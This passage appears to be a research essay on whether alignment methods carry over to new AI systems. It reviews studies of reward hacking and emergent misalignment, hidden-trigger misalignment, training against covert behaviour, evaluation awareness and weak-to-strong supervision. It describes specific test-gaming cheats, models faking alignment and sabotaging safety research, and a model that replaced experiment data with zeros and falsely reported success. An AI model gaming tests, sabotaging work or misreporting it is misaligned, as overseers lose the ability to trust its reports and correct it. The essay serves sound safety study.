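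Skill and theory are hard to separate in this work. The researchers had an explanation and derived experiments from it, but they didn't predict that the advice would work so well, and they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They had also tried many versions of the data, which was possible because each trial was fairly quick and a blackmail email is easy to recognise.

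### Misalignment that grew out of reward hacking

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. More reinforcement learning on the same reward doesn't seem to stop the cheating. In simple test environments, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training reliably raised the reward the agents could see, while their hidden safety scores did not improve and sometimes fell.

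In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways of cheating on programming tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before any test ran. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

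The model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing them. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones.

Anthropic next gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment then fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent. Anyone who had looked only at the chat-like tests would have concluded that the old method still worked.

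Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, but it doesn't learn to treat cheating as part of being a bad AI. The method reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude by the time the study came out.

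People who think skill applies only to the kind of system it was learned on can cite this failure, in which an experienced laboratory applied its standard method to a changed system and the usual signs of success were misleading. The failure also fits the before-and-after argument, since a method can appear to work in every situation that resembles its training and still leave the dangerous behavior unchanged.

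People who trust practice can cite the rest of the same study. Researchers deliberately produced the failure in a laboratory before it caused a disaster, and they found remedies easy enough to use at once. The best-known remedy was a change to the prompt that went against the natural habit of forbidding bad behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tried strongly forbidding cheating partway through training. Their model cheated less for a short time, then resumed because cheating still earned the reward.

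Both readings are fair, but the second depends on tests that reveal the misbehaviour, and future tests may not. Anthropic could compare remedies because it had tests that did. The model was also quite artificial, since, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic had found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without being told about them.

### How far the result and its remedies travel

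Other teams soon tried the experiment on other models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used open models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, a small model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65 per cent of the time, but its average across the tests was only 12.8 per cent. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a more varied set of tasks. Both learned to cheat often, and the GPT-OSS model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero.

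Yudelson and Ivanov aren't sure why. Both models do become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. Perhaps training on many different cheats teaches a model a set of tricks instead of a character, or perhaps the invented documents in other studies had already linked cheating with malice. A researcher who had studied the effects of reward hacking in Claude would have predicted the wrong result for Kimi.

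Jose and Stastny reproduced the original result with the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and inoculation prompting also worked for them. They then tested the usual explanation for why it works. If a model becomes misaligned because it associates cheating with being bad, teaching it beforehand that cheating is compatible with good behaviour should protect it. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents they had written to teach it this. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged.

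After learning to cheat, models that had been given the documents were more misaligned than models that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in the group with the documents less than 1 per cent of the time. The documents had caused some misalignment before the cheating began, but mostly on one test, and the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

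This case is useful because a prediction about an untried method failed even though it was derived from a plausible theory. The theory still had some value, because when Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new association, between cheating and a particular style of ethical reasoning, the model did generalise as the documents suggested. They think it is easier for documents to add an association than to override one from the model's initial training. That is a better theory than the first one, but they arrived at it after the experiment.

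Some remedies also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure computer code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It passed the standard tests, but when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 0.41 per cent were misaligned.

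A tester could easily miss a rate that low. The chance of seeing at least one bad answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent at about 730 tries. That is for a tester who already knows to ask for code, and somebody who didn't know what had gone into the training data would be unlikely to guess it.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness in these experiments. After GPT-4.1 was trained on one set of deliberately wrong trivia answers, misalignment returned when the inoculation prompt was repeated. It appeared in 21.6 per cent of answers if another model had written the training examples, and in 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a different model, including reasoning in the training examples also helped. Anthropic's version used examples that the model had written itself and that included its reasoning, which may be why it worked better. Dubiński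 and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning, so their results are a reason to look for hidden triggers in Claude but not evidence that it has them.

Developers also can't rely on standard safety tests to predict which models will go wrong. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. Most of the safety benchmarks they checked didn't predict which models would learn to exploit such users. Model size wasn't a consistent predictor either. Larger models were less harmful when playing a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more harmful when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81). The models all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, but the reversal suggests that a trend from small models to large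 ones in one setting can reverse in another.

### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train away covert behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues defined this as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. On a broad range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the gain weakened only slightly when the models were trained further to improve their abilities.

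This is a roughly thirtyfold drop, and it carried over to new situations, so it is one of the better results for practice. But the researchers also found that the models often noticed they were being tested and behaved covertly less often when they noticed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so at a rate r when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

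(1 − a) · r.

A measured rate of 0.4 per cent then means a true rate of 0.8 per cent if the model recognises half of the tests, and 4 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. For recognition to explain the whole fall from 13 per cent, o3 would have had to go from recognising none of the tests to 97 per cent. That is hard to believe, so the training probably did reduce covert behaviour, though perhaps by a factor of less than thirty.

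By 2026 the problem had become rare in most leading models but had not gone away. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one of those 11, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models, including two from OpenAI, never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most sometimes did so openly.

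These figures don't reliably rank the models, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few of them, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and may not have found the version that would make another model act covertly. The sample is also small. By the usual statistical formula, a model with no covert actions in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent.

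### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a new model has more of it than the last one, a researcher can't tell from a falling misbehaviour rate whether the model has improved or is only better at spotting tests, even if she has tuned many models before.

She can't correct for this by assuming that every model behaves worse in use than in tests. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, and it also sabotaged the most. The connection was weak within its runs, since it acted covertly in 7 of the 12 where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. Still, a model that thinks a situation is fictional could behave worse in it than it would in reality. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Khursheed and colleagues describe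 an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show that testing alignment became more difficult in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most measures of alignment but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test therefore underestimates its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

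Practitioners have begun to adapt their tests. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can recognise a given test, which helps testers identify their most obvious ones. Other researchers have changed a model's internal activity to make it act more as it would in ordinary use. Each method restores some of the value of testing, but the last also needs evidence that the altered model behaves as the unaltered one would outside a test.

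### Supervisors weaker than the model

People could recognise all the failures so far when they saw them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to simulate the harder change, in which the supervisor knows less than the model. Unlike Cotra's sandwiching, which uses people, their method used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors, so they could run experiments quickly.

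They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. If W is the score of the weak supervisor, S the score of the strong model it trained, and C the score of the strong model trained on correct answers, the share of the gap recovered is

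(S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose a weak model scores 60 per cent, a strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 75, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 90. Training on the weak labels has then recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reported about that share when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. GPT-4 did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, presumably because it already knew a good deal about the tasks and the labels only had to indicate what to do. Adding a training term that favoured confident answers raised the share to nearly 80 per cent.

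The result was much worse for training the reward models used in RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably perform poorly on superhuman models without further work. No method worked well on every task. Encouraging confident answers helped most on language tasks, while the best method for chess puzzles was to pass the supervision up through models of intermediate strength, much like the approach proposed in the stepwise argument.

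The team needed the correct answers to find out which method suited which task, and it checked its results against them many times while developing the methods. It held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until late in the project. This guards against fitting the methods to the models and tasks used in development, but the team still needed correct answers to compare the methods. People supervising a superhuman model would not have correct answers to the hardest questions. They would have to choose a method based on experience with easier questions, and in these experiments the best method varied by task.

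Burns and colleagues name two further differences between their experiments and the real problem of humans supervising superhuman models. Future models will predict human behaviour very well, so they may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks. No such text exists for superhuman tasks, so superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out.

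Later work has studied the limits of weak-to-strong generalization and looked for better kinds of supervision. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors and finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns that a strong model trained on weak labels for too long learns the supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of labelling them, which is easier because it only has to suggest a useful improvement. This helped on tests of instruction following and scientific knowledge, but the method depends on filtering out bad criticism. The researchers could tell that it was working because both tests have known answers.

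### Whether people can still check the models directly

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic assessed how much of the hard problem anyone had yet encountered. He argued that people could still understand what models were doing by reading records of their actions, though help from another model saved time with some of the longer ones. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad reasons and took invented scenarios to be real. On this view, the repairs to Claude confirm what few people doubted, that people can fix faults they can see.

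Hubinger also compared his earlier forecasts with what had happened. At the start of 2024 he had given a 5 to 10 per cent chance that initial training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent because models trained only to predict text had kept behaving as predictors, as he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that they would. This is a modest success for explicit reasoning, since they published the argument before the larger models existed. He had put the greatest risk, 20 to 25 per cent, on training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company. He thought developers had hardly begun such training, so neither practical methods nor theory had yet been tested on the case he considered most important.

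A year later, his claim still seems largely right about what models do. Lynch and colleagues could read Gemini's plan to interfere "subtly" and see which file it had replaced. They used GPT-5.5 to sort all 240 runs, but people reviewed the main cases. Computer checking had already replaced direct reading for AI-written proofs, but a computer can't check an agent's honesty that way.

The claim that alignment methods held as language models changed has weakened for methods of finding out why models act as they do. Anthropic's studies of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them, and its awareness of being tested did not always appear in what it wrote. People now sometimes need to look inside a model to learn something they could have read in its written reasoning a year earlier. Hubinger had expected this, and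 he recommended research into models' internal workings partly because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned under test without getting better at hiding its thoughts about doing so.

Anthropic's confidence also fell slightly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties and cited the company's earlier rating of very low alignment risk for the more capable Fable 5. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had learned from experience, as practitioners say they will, that its earlier tests had left it too confident.

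Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to get a training run right without being able to check the result. Their best evidence would then come from testing the same training beforehand on models built to have known faults, and from predicting when a given kind of training leads to good behaviour. Practitioners cannot yet reliably make such predictions. Kutasov and colleagues had strong results on several generations of Claude, but they say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what the same techniques will do in new settings.
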